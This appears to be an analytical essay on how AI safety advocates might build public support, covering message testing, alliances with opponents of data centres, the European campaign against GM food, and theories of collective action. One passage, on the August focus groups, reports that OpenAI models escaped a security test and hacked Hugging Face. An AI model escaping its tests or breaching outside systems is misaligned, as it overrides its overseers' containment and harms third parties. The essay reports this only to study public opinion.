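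There are some reasons to be careful with the environmental result. According to Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donors, its founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and now advises the lab. Its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Registering an analysis in advance does not stop researchers from writing a better argument about the subject they know best. If the trial used only one argument for each harm, it could not separate people's concern about the harm from the effect of better writing.

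Another experiment supports the result, however. The economist Abel Brodeur and coauthors showed people messages about AI's energy use, and the negative ones increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. It hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. This suggests that experts have no special advantage on the subject, but also that a campaign they lead can have other people deliver its message.

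### Jobs, children and extinction

In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues published a message test from the United States. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Over two days in October, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important.

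Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth of the six.

The test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them would lead to action. Even a message that came last might persuade some people to write to a representative, and the winner might persuade nobody. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This may partly explain why job loss scored only 58 in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, so it cannot confirm or contradict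 that theme's win in Britain.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They take catastrophic risk seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make the extinction messages fail. But Seismic already favoured reaching people through everyday concerns, and the results support that strategy. The results also depend on which messages were tested. One badly received message about AI therapy lowered the mental health average, and three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction.

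Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and may defend themselves by dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of very rapid progress in AI seems unrealistic to them.
- People engage more easily with information that they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

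The authors did not examine any of these explanations directly in the message test, and they say they have no experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. To test the idea about exponential growth, they would have needed messages that differed only in how fast AI was predicted to improve.

Some of the results bear on the other two ideas. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did not fail, as they should have if fear of death were the main obstacle. Focus group participants also kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, so death does not always put people off. The idea about personal experience fits the success of the messages about jobs better, but people over 65 responded especially strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although most Americans that age have retired. People without children ranked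 the messages about children second. They were probably thinking of others, as the British trial suggests.

The authors acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although no such war had taken place. They reply that people knew about Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But most of the film's American viewers had never lived through an air raid, so a realistic story may let people imagine a danger they have never experienced.

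The LessWrong post replaces the point about personal experience with the argument that a story needs a victim to rescue and extinction leaves no survivors. This is a reasonable guess, and it suggests an easy remedy, which is to describe people preventing a catastrophe instead of a world in which everyone has died. Neither group of researchers is known to have tested such a message.

### What people say would move them

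Message tests often ask people which appeal they like best, but people may not know what would make them act. Extinction Rebellion's British branch worked with researchers to compare the appeals people say they prefer with the ones that make them act. In focus groups, people said they preferred polite invitations to urgent instructions. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters then tested both on more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff (*Tell don't ask*, 2026).

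In the week before a local climate talk, each user saw one version of an advertisement for it. The text either made a polite request or gave an instruction, with a phrase about not standing idly by. The picture showed flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people. This made six versions, and the researchers counted how many users clicked to register interest.

LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that instructions won more clicks than requests, contrary to what the focus groups had said. An instruction with a picture of flooding worked best. Pictures of diverse people, meant to show newcomers that they were welcome, were less effective than pictures of flooding, as were the group's usual pictures of protest.

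Shreedhar thinks tone has to suit the situation, because a gentle request makes an emergency sound less urgent. She also says asking nicely backfires. The trial doesn't quite support that, since it compared two kinds of advertisement with each other but not with no advertisement. The polite request may have attracted fewer people than the instruction but driven no one away.

The results also varied by place, with people in Birmingham responding most and people in Cardiff least, even though Cardiff has the higher risk of flooding. In LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar suggests that a real risk has no effect on people who are unaware of it or don't connect it with climate change. The researchers could not measure how many of those who clicked came to the talk, so the trial compares what people say only with what they click.

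The climate advertising trial casts most doubt on the American test of AI messages, because picking the most compelling of four messages is quite close to what the climate focus groups did. It casts less doubt on the British trial, which assigned arguments at random and included a real petition. But it does not show that extinction messages work better than people say they do. The climate advertisements varied the tone and the picture but not the cause, and the winning picture showed a familiar, local harm. If anything, this favours concrete messages in a blunter tone than people say they like.

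### Whether to lead with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms and use the public pressure to win laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. For instance, an outcry over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against more dangerous systems. The LessWrong post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The campaign that followed the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, concerned harmful content on social media, but the resulting law gave Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, new powers that extend well beyond such content.

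This spillover is the weakest part of the case, as its supporters admit. A government can respond to an outcry over chatbots by setting an age limit and changing nothing else. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that such measures might pacify the public without building a wider ability to regulate AI, and might even provoke the industry into dismissing the subject as a moral panic.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what a campaign wants. In the July round of the focus groups, Engagious found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included safety tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way for companies to switch off AI in a crisis. A campaign for rules like these hardly needs to mention extinction. A campaign for a pause would find it harder to rely on anger about water use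 or teenagers' use of chatbots, because those problems have remedies that would cost the companies far less than a halt to development. It is hard to see why voters would insist on a pause unless they believed in some much greater danger.

*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes the more candid approach. It urges readers to tell friends, relatives and colleagues what they fear about AI, because people judge which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust. It argues that the American government could stop a race to superintelligence if this were its top priority, or perhaps its second or third. A campaign about everyday harms could make AI regulation popular for years without making the government prioritise stopping that race.

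Averages may also understate how useful an extinction message can be to a campaign. Suppose 5% of people find it the most compelling message they see and 60% find it the least. It would rank near the bottom, but if the 5% were willing to give up their weekends, it might recruit more activists than a message about jobs that half the public mildly prefers. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger brought people like themselves into AI safety, though they think such people are unusual. Neither message test was designed to identify people who respond this strongly.

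Whether to emphasise everyday harms or extinction depends partly on the audience. Everyday harms suit a town meeting, while extinction may suit a meeting with politicians. According to the LessWrong post, the campaign group ControlAI, with a staff of three, used warnings about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. A group that gives different messages to the public and to politicians has to make sure that neither audience would feel misled if it heard both. Hoes and Gilardi found that talking about extinction does not seem to distract people from present harms, so a campaign can discuss both openly.

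In that case, the order in which concerns are raised matters more than which ones are chosen. In July and August 2026, Engagious tested one sequence on conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to emerging and then future dangers, and ended with policies. In July, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe with quotes from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

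For the August groups, the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI models that had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to them. The participants began mentioning films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the new script included an admission that the risk sounded like a Hollywood film.

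This evidence is promising but weak. The participants differed between the two rounds, the script changed in more than one way, and the summary gives no figures for the size of the effect. Engagious does not say who paid for the work, which aimed to find a persuasive case for safety rules. Nobody tested the reverse order, so the groups cannot show that present harms have to come first. The groups do suggest that a real incident is more persuasive than a famous executive, at least to conservatives.

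The focus groups also help show whether the events of September weaken the case against leading with extinction. The September warnings came from insiders at AI companies, much like the quotations that had failed with conservatives in July. No clear shift in opinion followed, as Trippenbach and colleagues would have predicted. Politicians did take up the warnings, but the paper's argument is about mobilising the public, and the response of a senator who already wanted a ban is poor evidence against it.

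The Hugging Face incident is a bigger problem for their argument. They had written that an AI takeover had no precedent in human experience, and that much of the population might be incapable of engaging with the idea. An escape from a security test is far less serious than a takeover, but it gave the people in the August groups something definite to picture, and they engaged with it readily. The advice to begin with everyday harms may still be right, but the claim that most people cannot take in the larger danger looks weaker. A message test from October 2025 could not have included the incident, which happened nine months later.

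## Alliances with people who want something else

A campaign can grow faster by allying with a group that already has members and wants the same measure for its own reasons than by winning supporters one at a time with a good message. Residents fighting a data centre, for example, may have a mailing list, a lawyer and a speaking slot at the next council meeting, and few AI safety groups have any of these in the same town. But the residents keep their own aims, and they may decide the campaign's goals once they outnumber the experts.

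### What each side gives up

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because they had no legal competition that day. The bootleggers needed the Baptists because no politician could defend a law by saying that it helped bootleggers. The two groups never had to meet or agree on anything else.

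An alliance can be this loose only when both sides want exactly the same law. Suppose an AI safety group helps residents oppose a data centre, and the developer then offers to pay for new power lines and build a noise barrier. The residents may reasonably accept, and the safety group will have gained nothing. If they refuse for the group's sake, they give up the developer's offer because of a danger they may not believe in.

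Some on the left think the experts should do most of the compromising. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues that advocates who really believe their warnings of catastrophe should compromise on their preferred policies to prevent it. This is hard to dispute if the allies' measure would reduce the danger, as even a clumsy law on power supplies might, but fear of extinction gives advocates no reason to accept a measure that wouldn't make it less likely.

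Allies may also disagree about facts. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, local campaigns tend to focus on data centres' water use, a problem some AI safety advocates think is greatly exaggerated. Those advocates can repeat a claim they doubt, correct their partners in public, or keep quiet. Their partners have a similar problem, because some opponents of AI think talk of extinction is industry hype.

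A campaign can lose one ally by gaining another. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides, since construction union members build the data centres. The article suggests the building trades could still work with opponents, but a campaign that wants office workers, residents and electricians together will have to offer the electricians other work.

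### Drift, capture and substitution

Drift happens when a campaign's own people gradually change its aim. For example, a group that wants a pause might find that its posts about electricity bills attract the most readers, and hire someone who is good at writing them. Two years later it might mostly be lobbying for cheaper power, although nobody decided to drop the pause.

Capture occurs when people with different aims take control of an organisation. In 2004, candidates who wanted lower immigration ran for the board of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation whose members elect its directors. They argued that population growth harmed the environment. Members turned out in record numbers and voted them down, but the candidates might have taken control of a smaller organisation or one with less active members.

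Even when a campaign keeps its aim and its leaders, it can be ruined by substitution, in which a law satisfies the public but leaves the experts' problem unsolved. In the 1950s the chemist Linus Pauling and other scientists warned that fallout from nuclear tests was getting into milk and children's bones. Many of them also wanted to end the arms race, and fear of fallout gave them a mass audience. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty protected people from fallout, which was what most of them had asked for, but the three countries moved their tests underground. The United States carried out well over half of its nuclear tests after the treaty. The historian Paul Boyer dated the start of a long period of public apathy about nuclear weapons to 1963.

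An organisation's rules about who sets its aims can guard against drift and capture, but not against substitution, because a government can make its offer directly to the supporters. The experts can protect themselves only by persuading enough of those supporters beforehand to want the larger measure too, so an alliance doesn't let them put off persuasion for long.

### How Europe stopped growing GM food

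Some AI campaigners take hope from the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) food, in which a fairly small number of activists helped to stop a technology that large companies wanted to sell. The sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro trace the campaign to what Thomas Rochon called a critical community, in this case a scattered network of scientists, writers and activists who began working out objections to genetic engineering in the 1970s. Their objections included its effects on nature and the power it gave to seed companies. Most Europeans took no notice, and when two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes in February 1996, at a lower price than the ordinary kind, it sold well.

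The following month, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. BSE was unrelated to genetic modification, but it gave people a reason to doubt official assurances about food. That autumn Greenpeace activists met the ships bringing the first American GM soya to European ports. It was already mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

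The campaigners had different aims. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were worried about wildlife, and consumer organisations about shoppers' right to know what they were eating. Organic growers feared that pollen from GM crops would contaminate their own. The Confédération Paysanne, a French union of small farmers, was fighting industrial agriculture in general, and development charities objected to patents on seeds. Each group had a reason to keep GM crops out of Europe, so they could share that demand without settling their differences.

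Opponents of GM food put pressure on retailers as well as governments. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger competitors followed within about a year. Schurman argued in 2004 that the structure of the food industry made this possible. A few large chains were competing for shoppers' trust, and they had almost nothing to lose by dropping GM ingredients because no shopper had asked for them.

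In early 1997 the European Commission authorised a GM maize over the objections of most member governments. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks, and 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the European Union (EU) had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Green parties were in government in several countries by then. No law declared a moratorium, but the EU authorised no new GM plant between October 1998 and May 2004.

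Under the moratorium, GM products waited years for a decision even after the EU's own scientific committees had given favourable opinions on them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay. It also found that bans in six member countries were not based on proper risk assessments, though it did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. There was stronger evidence for some worries about wildlife. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects among GM beet and oilseed rape, because farmers could use more effective weedkillers on them.

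Many people objected to GM crops mainly for reasons other than toxicology. Around 2000, Claire Marris and colleagues held focus groups in five European countries. Participants asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would profit from them, and who would be held responsible for unforeseen harm. Laboratory research could not answer these questions, and neither could a new favourable opinion from a scientific committee.

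### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI campaigners can fairly compare their early years to those of the GM critics, who also spent a long time talking mostly to one another. The GM campaign shows that a public can turn against a technology within three years, and that the trigger may have no logical connection to the experts' argument. The campaign also succeeded without huge marches, because a few people in costume could get a story into the newspapers.

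However, GM food was much easier to refuse than AI. It gave shoppers little they wanted, and ordinary soya was available at about the same price. More than a billion people use AI, and many would notice if it stopped improving. AI companies also have no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets that were nervous about selling GM food. European governments had no reason to fear that a rival would gain a military advantage from GM crops, as they might with AI.

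The two campaigns also differ in what would count as success. By 2018 European farmers were growing about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers were growing more than 70 million. European livestock ate imported GM soya throughout, and the EU's 2003 labelling rules did not cover meat, milk or eggs from these animals. In 2007 Greenpeace presented a million signatures asking the Commission to close this gap. The campaign had largely succeeded for shoppers who only wanted GM ingredients out of their own food. But a halt confined to Europe would do little for someone worried about superintelligence, because an uncontrolled system built in California or China would endanger Europeans too.

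The moratorium also outlasted the scientific case for it, which matters to anyone who wants a pause only until AI is safe. If the experts one day wanted to lift the pause, their allies might block them, because artists, unions and residents would have their own reasons to keep it and nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe.

### Data centres on the ballot

The closest thing to a mass movement on AI in the United States is the opposition to data centres. Fortune (2026), citing figures from the research firm Data Center Watch, reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. This roughly matched the total for all of 2025.

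Growth then slowed. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that the firm counted 45 projects and 843 groups for the second quarter. The project totals include both projects that opponents stopped and projects they delayed, which developers may still build. The large technology companies expected to invest another $745 billion in 2026. Comparing that sum directly with the $68 billion would exaggerate the opponents' effect, because a project's announced value covers several years of spending.

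Opponents of large data centres come from both the left and the right. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) reports that Nick Owens, a Republican, and Austin Baurichter, a left-leaning independent, founded Conserve Ohio, which helped put bans on large data centres to the vote in ten towns. In the town of Oregon, near Toledo, the developer Vantage Data Centers and four union groups contributed $335,000 to fight a proposed restriction. Its supporters won after raising $4,600.

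They were part of a near-complete sweep. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures on 3 November 2026, and in 40 of them the side that wanted limits on data centres prevailed. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* gives 44 out of 45. Part of the difference may lie in Maine, where Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) lists eight towns with measures and Bonatesta includes only four. Bonatesta's breakdown shows how much the measures varied:

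| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned some, usually the largest | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Introduced zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required a public vote on certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
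| Expressed opposition, with no legal force | 2 | Illinois |
| Declined to express support, with no legal force | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Refused to rezone land or open it to data centres | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada |
| Rejected terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected a new review requirement, the one result that favoured developers | 1 | North Dakota |

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates what voters decided by describing every result outside North Dakota as a ban or a halt to all planned facilities. Fewer than half of the measures were bans, and nine had no legal force. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures, so the sweep reflects Ohio more than the country as a whole.

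The voters' reasons were mostly the local ones pollsters had already found, such as noise and energy use, though WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) also mentions officials' secrecy about projects. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he asked people about their problems. Other campaigners see the fight as part of a long struggle over polluting industry in Black neighbourhoods.

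The issue mattered less when voters chose candidates. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, cites an October poll in which less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. A ballot measure avoids this problem for campaigners because people vote on data centres alone, so those who care far more about food prices can still vote for the ban.

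### Whether fewer data centres make AI safer

AI companies need enormous computing power to train more capable models, so in principle a shortage of data centres would slow them down. Many of the new limits cover the kind of data centre these companies need. The common threshold in Ohio is 25 megawatts of electrical demand, and the largest AI campuses use hundreds of megawatts or more. But the limits also cover big data centres that have little to do with advanced AI, and Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticises the national moratorium that Senator Sanders proposed for doing the same.

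But a company that can't build in one town can try the next. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, and concludes that the moratorium should be national. The Center for AI Safety replies that even a national ban would push construction abroad, and that engineers can make models more capable by using existing computing power more efficiently.

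The bans also come too late for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. WVXU reports that Ohio projects with permits or already under construction will largely go ahead, so the bans mainly affect sites that would have opened later. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers and investors, adds that existing data centres may command higher rents as new ones become harder to build. The backlash could give a company that secured its sites early an advantage over its rivals. This might leave fewer companies for a regulator to watch, but it would not make any of them more careful.

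Moving construction abroad could even hinder an international pause. Governments would probably enforce one by inspecting the largest data centres, and the United States can most easily inspect those on its own territory. Some people who fear extinction therefore oppose a purely American moratorium and want a treaty that uses data centres to verify compliance.

The better argument for joining these campaigns is political. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Companies would then have to accept some regulation before they could build again. How much this would help depends on what the legislation covers, and if Congress is under pressure over electricity prices, it might focus on those prices.

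### Leicht's case against a movement

The AI policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, set out the most detailed argument against popular mobilisation in 2025. Besides warning of association with extremists and accusations of astroturfing, Leicht argues that people join a movement for its broad ideas and specific demands, then judge its success by progress on those demands. A movement that changes its demands therefore looks treacherous to its members and may split.

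AI safety experts have to change their demands, he argues, because they don't yet know which policies will work. A movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level of ability would now have an unworkable demand. So would one built around a fixed limit on the computing power used for training, since developers can also improve a model after its main training or let it compute for longer when it answers. Safer demands, such as transparency or protection for whistleblowers, are too dull to draw people to a protest.

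A movement can survive a change in the policy it campaigns for if its members can see the harm shrinking. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. A campaign to reduce the risk of extinction has no such measure of progress, and some apparent victories might even increase the risk. For example, a company that stopped releasing its best models might go on using them in secret.

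Leicht expects that, without visible progress or a stable demand, the members will turn to grievances that are easier to act on, such as the environment, inequality or dislike of technology companies. Politicians would then respond to the general wish for AI regulation with laws that do little for safety. He prefers separate groups with narrow constituencies, and his model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by backing laws against child sexual abuse imagery.

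PauseAI partly addresses this by making a single demand, an international pause, and giving its groups a charter that it can revoke. The charter offers some protection against drift and capture within PauseAI, because a local branch that took up another cause could lose the name. But it gives PauseAI no authority over Conserve Ohio or a union, and it cannot stop a government from offering the public something easier to deliver than a pause.

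A demand to stop is also less likely to go out of date than Leicht suggests. In 2023 PauseAI campaigned against training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and companies passed that point long ago. But campaigners who wanted to stop then can still call for a stop now without feeling disloyal. The technical details would matter again once a government began drafting the agreement, but by then experts would be doing most of the work. Leicht's example of Brexit supports PauseAI on this point, since people with many different complaints united behind one simple demand and won. He is right that they did not stay united afterwards.

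Other campaigners think he has the priorities backwards. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the campaign group Humans First, says that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI in some form and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners must approach the subject by "side roads", through parents and people living near data centres. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in Seismic's polling, so they think joining a coalition would do little to make it less prominent.

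### The predictions after a year

Events in 2026 most clearly support Leicht's point that a movement is hard to sustain without visible progress. Transformer reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco on 21 March. Understanding AI calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. One weekend in July, protesters against data centres gathered in 142 places across 42 states. They were opposing specific buildings that local councils could refuse, and dozens of towns had already shown that refusal worked. Data centres also affect people now, through bills and noise, so visible progress may explain only part of the difference.

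His prediction of capture has not come true so far, because the stronger grievances developed outside the AI safety movement, and people could campaign about water without taking over PauseAI. The accusations have mostly run in the other direction. AI supporters claim that Humans First, which has conservative leaders and called July's day of protest, is a front for other interests, according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*.

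Sanders moved towards the experts, which one would not expect from Leicht's argument. Asterisk notes that his statement on the moratorium raised the environment and electricity costs first and AI safety last. Six months later he was sponsoring a permanent ban on superintelligence. He had changed his main demand, with no sign that supporters felt betrayed. A senator can do this more easily than a movement whose members voted for the old demand, so his case is a fairly weak test of Leicht's claim.

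McCoy and Sherman can cite Sanders as evidence that populist politics gets existential risk a hearing, but experts' direct access to him may explain it instead. He had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the subject, in February, before he introduced the moratorium. ControlAI also won over British parliamentarians without a mass following, so experts can evidently be heard without allies. McCoy's claim about power is stronger, because the residents of Oregon, Ohio, beat opponents with 73 times their money, and no campaign about extinction has done that.

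Substitution now looks like the most serious of the three dangers. In September the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to protect other customers from the electricity costs of large new users, though Senate Democrats blocked it before the election. If Congress passes something similar and electricity bills stop rising, many opponents of data centres will have got what they wanted without any AI company having to test its models more carefully. Leicht's preferred alternative has the same weakness. Conserve Ohio is the kind of narrow group he recommends, and its members could be satisfied by measures that do nothing about AI.

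Understanding AI doubts that residents will stay involved with AI once they have stopped the data centre near them. Ohio may show whether this is true. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would prohibit large data centres. AI safety groups could ask its volunteers, while they are still organised, whether they would also support rules on AI models.

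## Turning agreement into participation

The volunteers collecting signatures for Conserve Ohio are unusual, because most people who agree with a campaign drop out at one of Klandermans's later steps. Some stay at home because one person's effort seems to make no difference, and others because nobody they know is going.

### Why a self-interested person stays at home

The first of these reasons is the free-rider problem, which Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People can enjoy a campaign's results without helping, so a self-interested person takes part only if

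*p × B > C*

where *p* is the chance that this person's act decides the outcome, *B* is what they would gain from success, and *C* is what taking part costs them.

People may have little self-interested reason to act even when their survival is at stake and *B* is therefore enormous. Suppose a woman values her life at $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use, and believes that a pause would cut her chance of being killed by AI by ten percentage points. *B* is then $1 million. If her presence at a march has a one in ten million chance of bringing about a pause, going is worth ten cents to her, and the train fare is $40. Even if she were certain to die without a pause and to live with one, going would be worth only a dollar.

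The result reverses if she cares even a little about other people. About eight billion people would share the benefit of a pause. If she values a stranger's life at a millionth of her own, *B* rises to about $8 billion, and the march is worth $800 to her. In 2007, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made a similar argument about voting. In a larger electorate each voter has less influence, but the outcome affects more people, so for anyone who cares about others the two effects roughly cancel out.

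Nobody should take these sums too literally, since they also imply that she must march every weekend, and *p* might even be negative if a bad protest can put people off. But they suggest that fear for one's own life is a weak reason to join a very large campaign. 80,000 Hours says that each person has a modest effect, while the public as a whole could have a larger one than the AI companies. That is a good reason to act for someone who cares what happens to everybody, but not for someone who only wants to survive.

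Olson's reasoning also explains why the industry organises so easily. A company that would lose $10 billion under a new law can sensibly spend up to $100 million if it thinks the spending has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping the law.

Olson's main explanation for why many people join campaigns anyway was selective incentives, which are benefits that only participants receive. For example, the National Rifle Association, an American gun owners' organisation, has offered its members a magazine, insurance and training courses. In William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, those that offered selective incentives tended to be more successful.

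Other researchers have added motives that Olson thought less important in large groups. Some people feel a duty to take part, some see themselves as the kind of person who does, and some have promised a friend that they would. None of these motives weakens as the crowd grows, because the reward comes from taking part rather than from winning. But a theory that counts every feeling as a benefit can explain any behaviour after the event. To find out which motives matter, researchers need to compare people who took part with similar people who did not.

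### Who went to Mississippi

The sociologist Doug McAdam found such a comparison in the records of Freedom Summer. In 1964 civil rights organisations recruited students, mostly white and from northern universities, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering black voters and teaching in temporary schools. Volunteers paid their own expenses and took a serious risk. At the start of the project, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner.

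McAdam found application forms from 959 people whom the organisers had accepted. Of these, 720 went to Mississippi and 239, about a quarter, withdrew. On the forms, applicants had said why they wanted to go, what they had done before, and whom the organisers should keep informed about them. In a 1986 paper, McAdam could therefore compare the two groups using answers given before anyone knew who would withdraw.

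Both those who went and those who did not had given committed, well-argued reasons for going. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and were much more likely to have close friends who were also going. Personal ties therefore distinguished the two groups better than conviction did.

Conviction may still be important. Everyone in the comparison had volunteered for something dangerous, so their convictions can't have varied much. Likewise, a researcher who studied only professional basketball players might conclude that height matters little in the game. McAdam also did not assign friends at random, so people with activist friends may differ from others in ways the forms did not record.

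McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the data in 1993 and qualified the result. A friend's influence depended on whether it supported an identity the applicant valued, such as being a Christian or a teacher, and other people in the applicant's life could have the opposite influence. PauseAI's leaders rely on this research. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a local group where worrying about AI is ordinary can offset the influence of colleagues who find the subject embarrassing.

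People sometimes join a movement before they agree with it. When the sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists for a book published in 2008, nearly half said they had been undecided or in favour of abortion rights when they first became involved. Many had gone along because someone they knew invited them. An AI campaigner might therefore do better to bring a doubtful friend to a meeting than to send them an article.

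### Members, mailing lists and leaders

A campaign can use its recruits once or teach them to recruit others. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared more and less active local chapters of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. She found that the most active chapters combined mobilising with organising. Han uses "mobilising" to mean asking as many people as possible to do something easy, such as signing a petition. Organising takes longer, because a chapter gives people responsibility for part of the work, coaches them, and expects some of them to become leaders.

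Organising can grow much faster than mobilising, but only if people stay. A mailing list of 10,000 people with a 2% response rate produces 200 emails per appeal, and the next appeal starts from the same list. Ten organisers who each train two more every year become 270 after three years. If half of all organisers leave each year, only about 34 remain.

Han also describes lone wolves, activists who work alone and rely on information, for example by writing legal comments or research briefs. Much of AI safety's inside game fits this description.

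The political scientist Theda Skocpol thinks this kind of advocacy has weakened American politics. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), she describes the large federations that Americans once joined, such as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had local branches, elected officers and regular meetings. From the 1960s, professional groups with an office and a mailing list increasingly took their place. These groups could raise money from foundations or by post, so they had little need for members to attend meetings or take on leadership roles.

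In 2013 Skocpol used the same argument to explain the failure of an American climate bill. Environmental groups had negotiated with large companies over a plan to cap emissions. The bill narrowly passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. Skocpol argued that the groups had too little organised support in senators' home states, while campaigners for health insurance reform had built such support and won their law in 2010. The comparison is imperfect because President Obama put health care first, and raising energy prices is harder during a recession.

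Gun control is an even closer parallel to AI, because public support existed for decades without a mass movement. As early as 1959, about three-quarters of Americans told Gallup that people should need a police permit to buy a gun. In *Disarmed* (2006), the political scientist Kristin Goss asked why gun control had nothing to match the NRA. Part of her answer was that gun control groups lacked the steady funding that churches, foundations and government agencies gave to other causes. Advocates also tended to present guns as a technical problem of crime policy, and only later as a threat to people's children.

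The campaigners made matters worse by seeking sweeping national laws when they could have started with modest local ones, which would have given volunteers something to do and some early victories. When they did put a handgun ban to Massachusetts voters in 1976, they lost by more than two to one.

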